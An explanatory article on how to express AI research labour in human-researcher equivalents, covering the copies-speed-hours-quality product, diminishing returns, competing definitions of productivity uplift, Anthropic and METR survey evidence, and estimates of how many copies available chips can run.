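# Counting AI researchers in human equivalents: copies, speed, working hours and quality

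## What it means to count AI systems as researchers

A human-equivalent researcher is a unit of AI research work. One unit is the amount that contributes as much as one human researcher of a stated skill level working normal hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how automated research would affect technology and society, uses the idea informally, measuring "AI research effort" by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution.

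If a laboratory replaces each of its 1,000 researchers with 30 AI copies that have the same skills and work 30 times as fast, its 30,000 AI workers supply the labour of 900,000 researchers, 900 times what it started with. Forethought, a research group, put this scenario to five current or former employees of leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The scenario also assumed that the chips running the copies were additional to the computing power the company already had. None of the interviewees predicted that research would go 900 times faster; their guesses ranged from roughly 2 to 20 times.

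Most of what follows is about the gap between those two numbers, and about whether 900 was the right number to begin with.

### What a copy is

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers called its weights. Many sessions can run from the same weights at once. Each session is an instance with its own task and its own context, which is the text the model works from. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how this works for coding agents. At every step, the software on the user's side sends the model the whole context, which contains the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the full record of the work so far. The model responds, and the software adds the response and the result of any action to the record, then sends everything again. The servers that run the model keep no lasting state between calls.

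Instances of the same model differ only in their text records and the files they work on. Someone can pause an instance by no longer sending its record, and resume it a month later by sending the record again. They can also copy an instance halfway through a problem by duplicating the record and sending both copies. In the system that *Context Language Models* (2026) proposes, the context is literally a file, and creating or deleting a file starts or ends a helper instance. An instance also doesn't get tired, because its weights are the same at the thousandth step as at the first.

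The limits mostly concern memory, since a context is limited in length. In the system behind *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), one coordinating instance directed many others. Whenever its context neared the limit, the software replaced older exchanges with a summary but kept the task list and the details of instances still at work. An instance that runs for weeks therefore works partly from notes on what it did earlier. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a workflow that can resume from a saved session, but anything the record left out is lost, and a model running behind a different service may behave differently.

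These problems are minor compared with the benefit of copying, which is trained skill without the training time. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) pointed out that each new copy of an artificial intellect can start with all the knowledge its predecessors built up. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that a firm could copy its best engineer a million times with judgment and tacit knowledge intact, or copy a whole team that works well together. Computing power would then replace hiring and training as the limit on the firm's size. The essay's author is only 25% sure of the overall picture, but the point about copying is much more certain, since it requires only the same weights and the same record.

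### The simple product

The basic estimate multiplies four terms:

**human-equivalent researchers = copies × serial speed × running-hours factor × quality**

*Copies* is the number of instances working at the same time. *Serial speed* is how many times faster than a human one instance completes the same task from start to finish. The *running-hours factor* is the number of hours an instance works per year divided by the number a human researcher works. *Quality* is the ratio of the value of an hour of the instance's work to that of an hour of work by a human of the stated skill, after adjusting for speed. A quality of 1 means the two are equal.

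In the opening case the product is 30,000 × 30 × 1 × 1, or 900,000. The third term, for working hours, is 1 only because the 900-fold figure leaves them out. If a human researcher works 2,000 hours a year and an instance works all 8,760, the term becomes about 4.4 and the count rises to nearly 4 million. Whether to make that correction depends on what "30 times as fast" means. If it compares what a person and an instance finish in a calendar week, the 30 already includes nights and weekends, and the extra factor would count them twice.

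Quality is the term that fits the formula least well. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, on a chapter of Bostrom's later book, say it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor. Giving an AI researcher a quality of 3 implies that three ordinary researchers could do the same work. That may be reasonable for writing and debugging code, but the figure means much less when the AI has an idea that none of the three would ever have had.

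Raising one term can also limit another. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, a laboratory can use extra computing power to run more AI researchers or to let each one reason for longer, and it can turn better training into fewer but smarter models. So it is a mistake to multiply the highest plausible values of all the terms unless the same chips can deliver them all at once.

### Labour supplied and discoveries made

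The product measures research labour: the thinking and implementation work that goes into research. It does not measure discoveries, for two reasons.

Thirty copies working in parallel may get less than thirty times as much done as one, because they may try the same idea, wait for one another's results, or spend time keeping each other informed. One researcher interviewed by Forethought doubted that more workers would mean proportionally more projects, because "they just create more work for each other", reviewing each other's code until the whole project slows down. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which a person running at ten times normal speed does ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. The simple product is ten in both cases.

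Experiments also take time and computing power, however many researchers are waiting for the results. Most of the interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint in the 30-by-30 scenario, and one said that a backlog of experiments already existed with human staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. The same problem would limit a much larger workforce. In AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an imaginary company has 200,000 copies of a researcher who matches the best human, each 50 times as fast. Multiplying copies by speed gives 10 million top researchers, but the post's best guess is that progress would go about 20 times faster.

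### Where the idea comes from

The oldest version of the argument depends on the ability of a single machine, not on how many machines run or how fast. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could presumably design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

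Bostrom's 2009 essay *Superintelligence* lists faster processing, better architectures and algorithms, and easy copying as separate advantages. His 2014 book of the same name turns a similar list into three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5* compares these to the ways a baker might be better, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Speed, numbers and quality are three of the four terms in the product. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could eventually produce the others, but that each is especially good at different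 tasks. This is a reason to keep the terms separate for as long as possible before multiplying them.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The computing power used to train it can run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One million instances at those speeds would supply the labour of 10 to 100 million people, before accounting for their greater ability. The speed range warrants some caution because Amodei bases it on how quickly models read and write a page of text, and finishing a research task involves a good deal more than reading and writing.

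Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) imagines 50 million geniuses who can take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. Multiplying the two numbers gives the equivalent of 500 million geniuses working at human speed. Amodei offers the scenario as a thought experiment for a national security adviser, and the figure is best not read as an estimate.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he does not claim that progress would speed up by anything like these amounts. Instead, he borrows a question from economics and asks how much additional intelligence helps with a task when the other things the task needs stay the same. Answering it takes two ideas from economics, both of which come up whenever someone turns a count of AI researchers into a rate of progress.

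### Exponents below 1

Often more of an input gives more output, but less than proportionally. The usual way to write this is to raise the input to a power:

**output = input^a**

Quadrupling the input quadruples the output if the exponent is 1, but only doubles it if the exponent is 0.5. With an exponent of 0.5, tripling the output takes nine times the input. Economists call the exponent an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it by asking how many percent the output changes when one input changes by 1% and the others stay the same.

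Small changes in the exponent matter a lot when the input is large. With an exponent of 0.5, the 900-fold labour in the opening case produces a 30-fold gain, and with an exponent of one third, the gain is a little under 10-fold. In the simple model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, about 1,000 times the research effort produces more than a century of technological progress in a decade. If progress is treated as a single power of research effort, a tenfold gain from a thousandfold input corresponds to an exponent of one third.

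Research has diminishing returns for two reasons, each with its own exponent. The work of people researching at the same time overlaps, which the parallel exponent, λ, describes. Over time, researchers also find the easier ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort than the last. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this second effect is strong enough that steady progress has needed an ever-growing number of researchers.

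This casts doubt on Good's "unquestionably". If improvements get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, progress slows instead of accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calibrate how much feedback is needed for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. An explosion therefore does not follow from the definition of the machine, as Good thought, but it remains possible on these estimates.

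### Inputs that replace each other and inputs that are each needed

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other. If AI instances and human programmers do the same coding equally well and at the same speed, the team's labour depends only on their total number, so 10 humans and 90 instances provide as much labour as 100 instances or 100 humans.

Inputs are complements when the work needs some of each. Amodei uses the example of an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much once every plane has one. An air force with 10 single-seat planes can fly only 10 at once, whether it has 10 pilots or 9,000.

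Research labour and experiments are complements to some degree, and how far labour can replace experiments is probably the most important disagreement in this subject. Consider a ten-month project with five months of thinking and coding and five months of waiting for experiments to run. If the thinking and coding became 900 times faster, they would take about four hours, but the project would still take five months, so it would go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. But the extra labour could also reduce the waiting, by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and testing ideas at a smaller scale. If that halved the waiting, the project would take two and a half months and go four times as fast. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about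 how large such savings would be, and some thought that good researchers already choose their experiments about as well as anyone could.

Outside AI research, it can be harder to use less of the other inputs. Amodei mentions cell cultures, which grow at their own pace, and particle physics, where there is already too little accelerator data to test all the existing theories against each other. He expects AI systems to run into such limits at first and to find ways around many of them later, for instance by inventing an experiment in a dish that replaces one on live animals.

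Participants in a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts divided along similar lines, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Some expected AI to take over a growing share of AI research, with each bottleneck giving way as progress sped up. Others expected Amdahl's law to hold, so that the work AI could not do would limit the pace of the whole process. Toner, Beers and colleagues doubt that early evidence will settle the matter, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. For example, models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. One observer could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and another as a fault in the models' software tools that somebody would soon fix.

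## Which kind of human equivalence to use

The simple product suits an AI that can do a researcher's whole job, but the models that companies used in 2026 did only parts of the job while people did the rest. Expressing such a model's contribution in human terms requires comparing a team that has AI with the same team without it. There are several ways to make this comparison, and people tend to call all of them "productivity uplift".

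In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt separates four kinds of human equivalence. Serial labour acceleration is based on an imagined trade in which the company gives up AI and everyone who works there becomes X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The acceleration is the X at which the company would be equally happy with or without the trade. Parallel labour acceleration is defined the same way, except that the company grows X-fold instead, adding people whose skills and knowledge of the company are spread like those of the present staff. Acceleration of current work is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI. People measure the fraction of work done by AI in different ways, for instance as the share of lines of code that the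 AI wrote, and it isn't based on a trade.

Take an invented team of eight, each working 40 hours a week. Before AI, each person spent 20 hours writing code and 20 hours on everything else, such as choosing what to test, reading results and talking to colleagues. With AI, each person spends:

- 25 hours on everything else, which goes no faster than before
- 10 hours on coding that would have taken 25 hours by hand
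- 5 hours on dashboards and extra checks that would have taken 100 hours by hand

The AI writes 90% of the lines. Nobody would have bothered with the dashboards and checks before, and they are worth a tenth as much as core work that takes as long by hand.

| Notion | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | (25 + 25 + 10) hours' worth of core work ÷ 40 | 1.5x |
| Parallel labour acceleration | staff needed for a 1.5x speed-up if λ is 0.5, or 1.5² | 2.25x |
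| Acceleration of current work | (25 + 25 + 100) hours by hand ÷ 40 | 3.75x |
| Fraction of work done by AI | share of lines | 90% |

The third figure is so high because it counts a dashboard at the hours it would take to build by hand, though nobody would have spent them. The parallel figure is higher than the serial one because the work of additional people partly overlaps. (The λ of 0.5 is only for illustration.)

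Parallel acceleration is the measure to use for a headcount. The team would need 18 people to do as well without AI, so the AI is equivalent to ten more colleagues. Serial acceleration is more useful for estimating how fast research goes, and it is the main quantity Greenblatt wants AI companies to track.

### Why 90% of the code is not a tenfold speed-up

When AI does nine tenths of the coding, people can get ten times as much done only if writing code used to take up all their time and the AI needs no instructions or checking. In the invented team, writing code took half the week. Even if AI wrote faultless code instantly and took none of the team's time, the team would only get through its old mix of work twice as fast.

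The share is also uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents internal data on how AI speeds up the company's work, but press reports on it disagree about how much of the company's code its model Claude writes. The Decoder's headline is *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, while The Next Web's is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The naive rule would turn 80% into a fivefold speed-up and 90% into a tenfold one. The Next Web also reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a much smaller share on a different measure, with the company crediting Claude by September 2026 with leading about a quarter of its research and development.

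Companies have also begun to publish agent hours, which are easy to mistake for a headcount. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this is running time and does not mean three additional researchers. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that interactive agents' hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents also wait for people, who account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*.

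Getting from the amount of code to labour acceleration takes a model of what the code is for. Thomas Kwa works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, his simplest model gives:

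**serial labour acceleration = (growth in code output)^β**

With β at one half, eight times the code gives an acceleration of about 2.8x.

The formula assumes that code can partly replace other research work. Kwa finds that this assumption hardly affects the acceleration when code output grows eightfold. If the two are closer to complements, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding, so coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce that much code, and the acceleration is 2.75x. If they are close substitutes, researchers now spend nearly all their time coding, so coding only needs to be 4.2 times faster, and the acceleration is 3.07x.

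A change in the value of a line of code would matter much more. In an early METR experiment, developers wrote longer code for their tasks when they could use AI, very roughly 1.8 times as long. If the same applies at Anthropic, the eightfold growth shrinks to 4.4-fold and the acceleration to around 2x. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Each member of the invented team produces code that would take 125 hours to write by hand, up from 20, and the formula would give an acceleration of 2.5x when the true figure is 1.5x. Kwa thinks distortions that large are unlikely at Anthropic, and his central estimate there is also about 2.5x.

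### Which human counts as one

A count of human equivalents also depends on which human researcher is used as the unit. If five researchers contribute 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 units of progress a year, the median researcher contributes 1, the mean is 3 and the best contributes 10. A thousand AI instances that each contribute 3 units a year would equal 3,000 median researchers, 1,000 mean researchers or 300 of the best.

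The mean is the natural choice for measuring a workforce, because it is the only one of the three by which the five people count as five. They would equal 15 median researchers, or one and a half of the best. Greenblatt's parallel test implicitly uses the mean, since the imaginary newcomers have the same spread of skills as the staff. The result is therefore specific to one company, because doubling the labour of a laboratory full of exceptional researchers adds more than doubling that of an ordinary one.

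Definitions of full automation usually refer to the best people instead, since a company would presumably be slowest to replace them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That test covers only coding and refers to the company's own engineers.

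The comparison should also set a cutoff date for the human's tools. Greenblatt's earlier post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* compares AI with top experts who can use only the AI systems available by January 2023. Without that limit, an expert could always do at least about as well as the newest model by passing every question on to it, so the AI would in effect be compared with itself.

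### The 4x survey

The four notions matter most when a company publishes a number without saying which one it means. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document describing the model, reported a staff survey that put productivity uplift at 4x. The figure is a geometric mean, which a few very large answers raise less than they would raise an ordinary average, though Kwa calls it a median. The card also said that Anthropic took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience of the model. Anthropic did not publish the wording of the question or say how long staff spent answering it.

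The most straightforward reading of the 4x figure is that employees would have to work four times as fast to be as productive without AI. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely to be true. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If he came to believe the 4x figure, he would expect an Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four.

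Anthropic drew a less alarming conclusion from the higher number, estimating in the card that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40x. Greenblatt guessed that a serial acceleration of around 5x would be enough, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. People also disagree about how labour converts into progress, but that is a separate question. The 5x, 8x and 40x figures seem unlikely to be estimates of the same thing. Greenblatt suggests that the survey may have captured a general impression that matches no particular definition. If so, he doesn't object to the 40x, but he thinks Anthropic should say that the survey measured only a general impression.

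Two people could honestly give different answers about the invented team's week. One might say 3.75x after considering how long the week's tasks would have taken by hand, while the other might say 1.5x after considering trading AI for a faster brain. Nothing Anthropic published shows whether this happened in April. But in an earlier survey, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees estimated gains ranging from 30% to 700%. Different jobs could explain some of that range, and so could different readings of the question.

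METR, which had access to some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026. It concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing and granularity of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

Greenblatt proposes publishing the exact questions and surveying people who understand the different notions, even if they are not a representative sample. That seems right for this purpose, because if respondents interpret a question differently, the average of their answers has no clear meaning, even when the sample is representative. Greenblatt would also like a third party to run the surveys, which would guard against a company choosing the definition that suits it.

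### Measured speed-ups and reported ones

METR's experiments with software developers are the main alternative to asking people how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which of open-source developers' tasks could be done with AI, and compared how long the tasks took. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. A later round, with newer tools, found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x.

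METR thinks its newer figures are probably too low. In a February 2026 update, it explained that more and more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that these were likely the people AI helps most. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. The recorded time per task was also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

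Even without these problems, the experiment would not settle the dispute between 1.55x and 4x. It times individual tasks, so its result is closest to an acceleration of current work, and it leaves out the planning and discussion around those tasks. The finding about self-reports is probably its lasting contribution, though by 2026 people had more experience with AI and may have judged AI's effect more accurately.

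METR's later survey, *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), asked 349 technical workers separately about speed and about value, meaning what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. They reported a median speed-up of 3x, but a median gain in value of only 1.4x to 2x. We would expect this gap if people use AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped. The value question is also closer to serial labour acceleration, and its answers are much closer to Greenblatt's guess than to Anthropic's 4x.

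### From uplift to forecasts

The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, put current coding uplift at 2x. He treated METR's 1.04x as roughly a lower bound and gave some weight to Anthropic's 4x. He also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the project extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo guessed that this amount doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20x. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

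Anthropic's surveys alone would suggest a much faster trend. Their estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that growth reflects Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large step up, and correcting for it lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. A constant tendency to exaggerate would distort the trend less than the level, but a tendency that grew as staff became keener on AI would distort both.

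In November 2026 the project changed its forecasts because of evidence about a different quantity, the speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From about fifteen interviews and internal data, it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

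Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They warn that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress doesn't depend on labour alone. With the constants Greenblatt used in April, a 1.7x speedup in progress would require a serial labour acceleration of about 3.7x. If so, the 4x that he found very implausible for Mythos Preview was roughly right for the models Anthropic had half a year later.

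The choice of measure changes the forecast by more than a year. When Lifland and colleagues extrapolate self-reported labour uplift, they get a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7x acceleration, the median is February 2027. Three months before these forecasts, even the most aggressive version of that model put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%. They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

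Anthropic's own figures had been close to METR's. Its public August report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the overall effect plausibly exceeded 2. These figures also measure progress, so they should not go into a headcount.

### Can one number describe such uneven skills?

Greenblatt's earlier post describes what an AI that triples research labour might be like. It seems about as smart as a weak junior engineer and sometimes does really stupid things, but it is extremely knowledgeable, fast and persistent. No human researcher has that combination, so one could object that it makes no sense to call such a system equal to any number of researchers.

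Equivalence concerns the effect on output, so the AI doesn't have to resemble a human worker. In the same post, Greenblatt defines a labour acceleration of Y as whatever is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run Y times faster. The AI can reach that level by being brilliant at a few things or passable at many. The definition assumes that the company can spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries, and that it has had time, perhaps six months, to adapt its work. Without a budget, the measure would be ambiguous for any model that can do a task only with an extremely large amount of computing power.

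A commenter on the post raised a harder case, that of reasoning models trained partly with the help of other AI models, which generate data and grade answers. Perhaps no company could have built those reasoning models without this help, even with employees who thought twice as fast. By the definition, a fairly ordinary earlier model might then have more than doubled research labour, which is clearly not what Greenblatt had in mind. He replied that he meant to include only work that employees would do or typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The commenter answered that an AI could then score below 2x and still set off very rapid progress, for example by mass-producing training tasks that no human team would have written.

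So the reply works best while AI does the kinds of work that people already did. A later reply in the thread suggests adding a second test, which an AI would pass if overall AI progress became more than 1.5 times as fast. This test would catch most of the cases the narrower definition misses.

Unevenness also limits how the number can be used. In the invented team, the AI is worth ten additional colleagues only because eight people choose what to test and notice its mistakes. Ten times as much of the same AI would not be worth a hundred colleagues, and without the eight people the AI might be worth almost nothing. Multiplying copies by speed and quality to get a workforce makes sense only for a model that can do the whole job, including the parts it is worst at.

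## How many copies the available chips can run

The number of copies depends on hardware, and estimating it is mostly a matter of division:

**copies = chips running researchers × usable operations per chip per second ÷ operations per second for one human-speed researcher**

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, which can do about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. Outsiders can estimate the first two terms to within about a factor of ten. The last term is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how much text a model has to generate to do the work a person does in a given time. Reasonable estimates of that amount differ by a factor of more than 100.

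### From chips to tokens

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate one token, a model does about two operations for each parameter (each number in its weights) that it uses. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the computation per token depends on the number of these "active" parameters, not the total.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) does this calculation for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's computing power and capabilities, guesses that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so processing a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, 44% of its total.

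At full speed those chips would do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day, but Epoch AI uses around 10²⁵. This implies a utilisation, or share of full speed achieved, of about 12%. Epoch AI thinks utilisation is between 5% and 30%. It is low largely because a chip has to fetch the model's weights and the session's earlier text from memory for every new token, and can't calculate while it waits. Agents build up long records, which lengthens the wait, so a count based on operations alone can overstate how many agents the chips can run.

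Dividing operations per day by operations per token gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also estimated the number from usage. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for customers who reach the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. The two methods agree fairly well, and Epoch AI's combined estimate is 19 trillion tokens a day.

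### From tokens to people

One way to convert 19 trillion tokens a day into a number of people is to estimate how fast people think. In *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt lists several possible rates. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at 300 and can follow speech at about 400. One study of inner speech put thought at 380 words a minute, and Steinhardt uses that number because most of the others are close to it. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day.

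But the same study found that people think in condensed fragments, and that expressing these as full sentences would take about 4,200 words a minute. Language models mostly write full sentences, so the higher figure is arguably the right one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed a lower rate of 100 tokens a minute in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), and described it as a rough order of magnitude. Steinhardt also suspects that four tokens for three words is too few, and that two tokens a word might be more realistic.

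A model's token and a person's token aren't worth the same, so even a perfect measurement of thinking speed wouldn't make them comparable. Models are wordy, which tends to make each token worth less, but some of what they write is finished code, which a person would produce far more slowly than 380 words a minute.

The other approach counts the tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person an hour, so it doesn't need an estimate of thinking speed. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour a person would need. The table applies each conversion to the same 19 trillion tokens.

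| What counts as a human workday | Tokens in eight hours | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Clipped thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Full-sentence thought at 4,200 words a minute | 2.7 million | 7 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

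Epoch AI combines the 380-word figure with the task-based range to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An interval that wide seems about right, given how little anyone knows about the question.

The task-based rows deserve more weight than the others because they compare the model's work with people's work. But they are biased too, since they cover only well-specified software tasks that the model can do. Translation takes GPT-5 far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, while a vague research question could take far more, or GPT-5 could fail to produce a usable answer however many tokens it used.

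All of these figures already include the running-hours factor, because they divide the tokens generated in a full day by the human equivalent for an eight-hour day. So 7 million workers corresponds to about 2.3 million instances running around the clock at human pace.

### Ten million H100s

The imaginary company in the AI Futures Project post by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland has 10 million H100s. A fifth of its computing power runs AI researchers, each as good as the best human, and running one at human speed takes a fifth of an H100:

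10,000,000 × 1/5 = 2,000,000 chips running researchers

2,000,000 ÷ 1/5 = 10,000,000 human-speed researchers

(The company would actually run fewer copies at higher speed. The post's speeds also already allow for the AIs working day and night.)

The result depends heavily on the figure of a fifth of an H100 per researcher. Greenblatt worked backwards to this figure from the numbers for copies and speed in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how AI might develop, so it isn't an independent measurement. He says his own estimate gives similar numbers, and that the figure is in the same range as the human brain. A second of human thought may be equivalent to between a tenth of a second and a full second of computation on an H100.

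The brain comparison is weak support because nobody knows to within a factor of ten how many operations a second the brain does, and there is no reason a model should need the same number. Assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's chips are equivalent to only about 100,000 workers, about 70 times fewer than the token method gives.

A better check uses the GPT-5 numbers. At 12% utilisation, a fifth of an H100 does about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second. If a token takes 300 billion operations, that is 160 tokens a second, or nearly 600,000 an hour, which is in the middle of the range GPT-5 used per human hour of software work. So the post in effect assumes that an AI as good as the best human researcher would need about as much compute per hour of human work as GPT-5 did on tasks it could already handle. This is a strong assumption, though it might be true,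 since the company in the post has already made a lot of progress on efficiency. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, started from the prices of models and chips and got half an H100 for each hour of expert labour, again only on tasks that models can already do. With that figure, the company has 4 million researchers.

Token use matters more. Reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer, and an agent may try several solutions and discard most of them. If the AI researchers need ten times as many tokens for each task as the example assumes, each one needs two H100s to keep up with a human, and the count falls from 10 million to 1 million. The chips could still run 10 million sessions at a tenth of human speed, but the total labour would be the same as from 1 million at full human speed. Starting from Milkweed's half an H100 instead, using ten times the tokens would reduce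 the count to 400,000.

Greenblatt and Lifland accept that heavy use of reasoning could mean fewer and slower researchers at first. They expect the numbers to recover quickly as costs fall, so the starting count may matter less than how fast it grows.

### Growing 25-fold a year

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the best-known estimate of that growth by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5x a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about 10x a year. Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25x a year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4% a year.

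The 10x figure is based partly on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue from theory that, very roughly, doubling the effective compute used in training halves the cost of running a model as capable as earlier ones. Effective training compute was growing by more than 10x a year (4.5x from more hardware and 3x from better algorithms), so running costs should fall at about that rate.

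They describe AI research effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort. This compares annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%, which makes the difference look larger than comparing doubling times does. The AI population doubles about every two and a half months and the human one about every 18 years, a ratio of around 80, which is still enormous. If a population of 100,000 AI researchers grew 25x a year, it would pass the world's roughly 10 million human researchers in 17 months.

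The estimate assumes that all of this progress goes into running more copies and none into making each copy smarter. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think 25x is too low for total research effort, and they leave out a further 3x a year from improvements after the main training run. But they consider a much slower case, in which AI matches human researchers only after companies can no longer scale up training runs. Computing power for running models then doubles each year and efficiency grows 2.5x, for a combined 5x a year. At that rate, the 100,000 researchers would take almost three years to pass 10 million.

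### What the 2026 figures add

Growth of 2.5x a year in computing power now looks slightly low. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts growth in the world's total AI computing capacity at about 3.3x a year since 2022. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster. OpenAI's grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.
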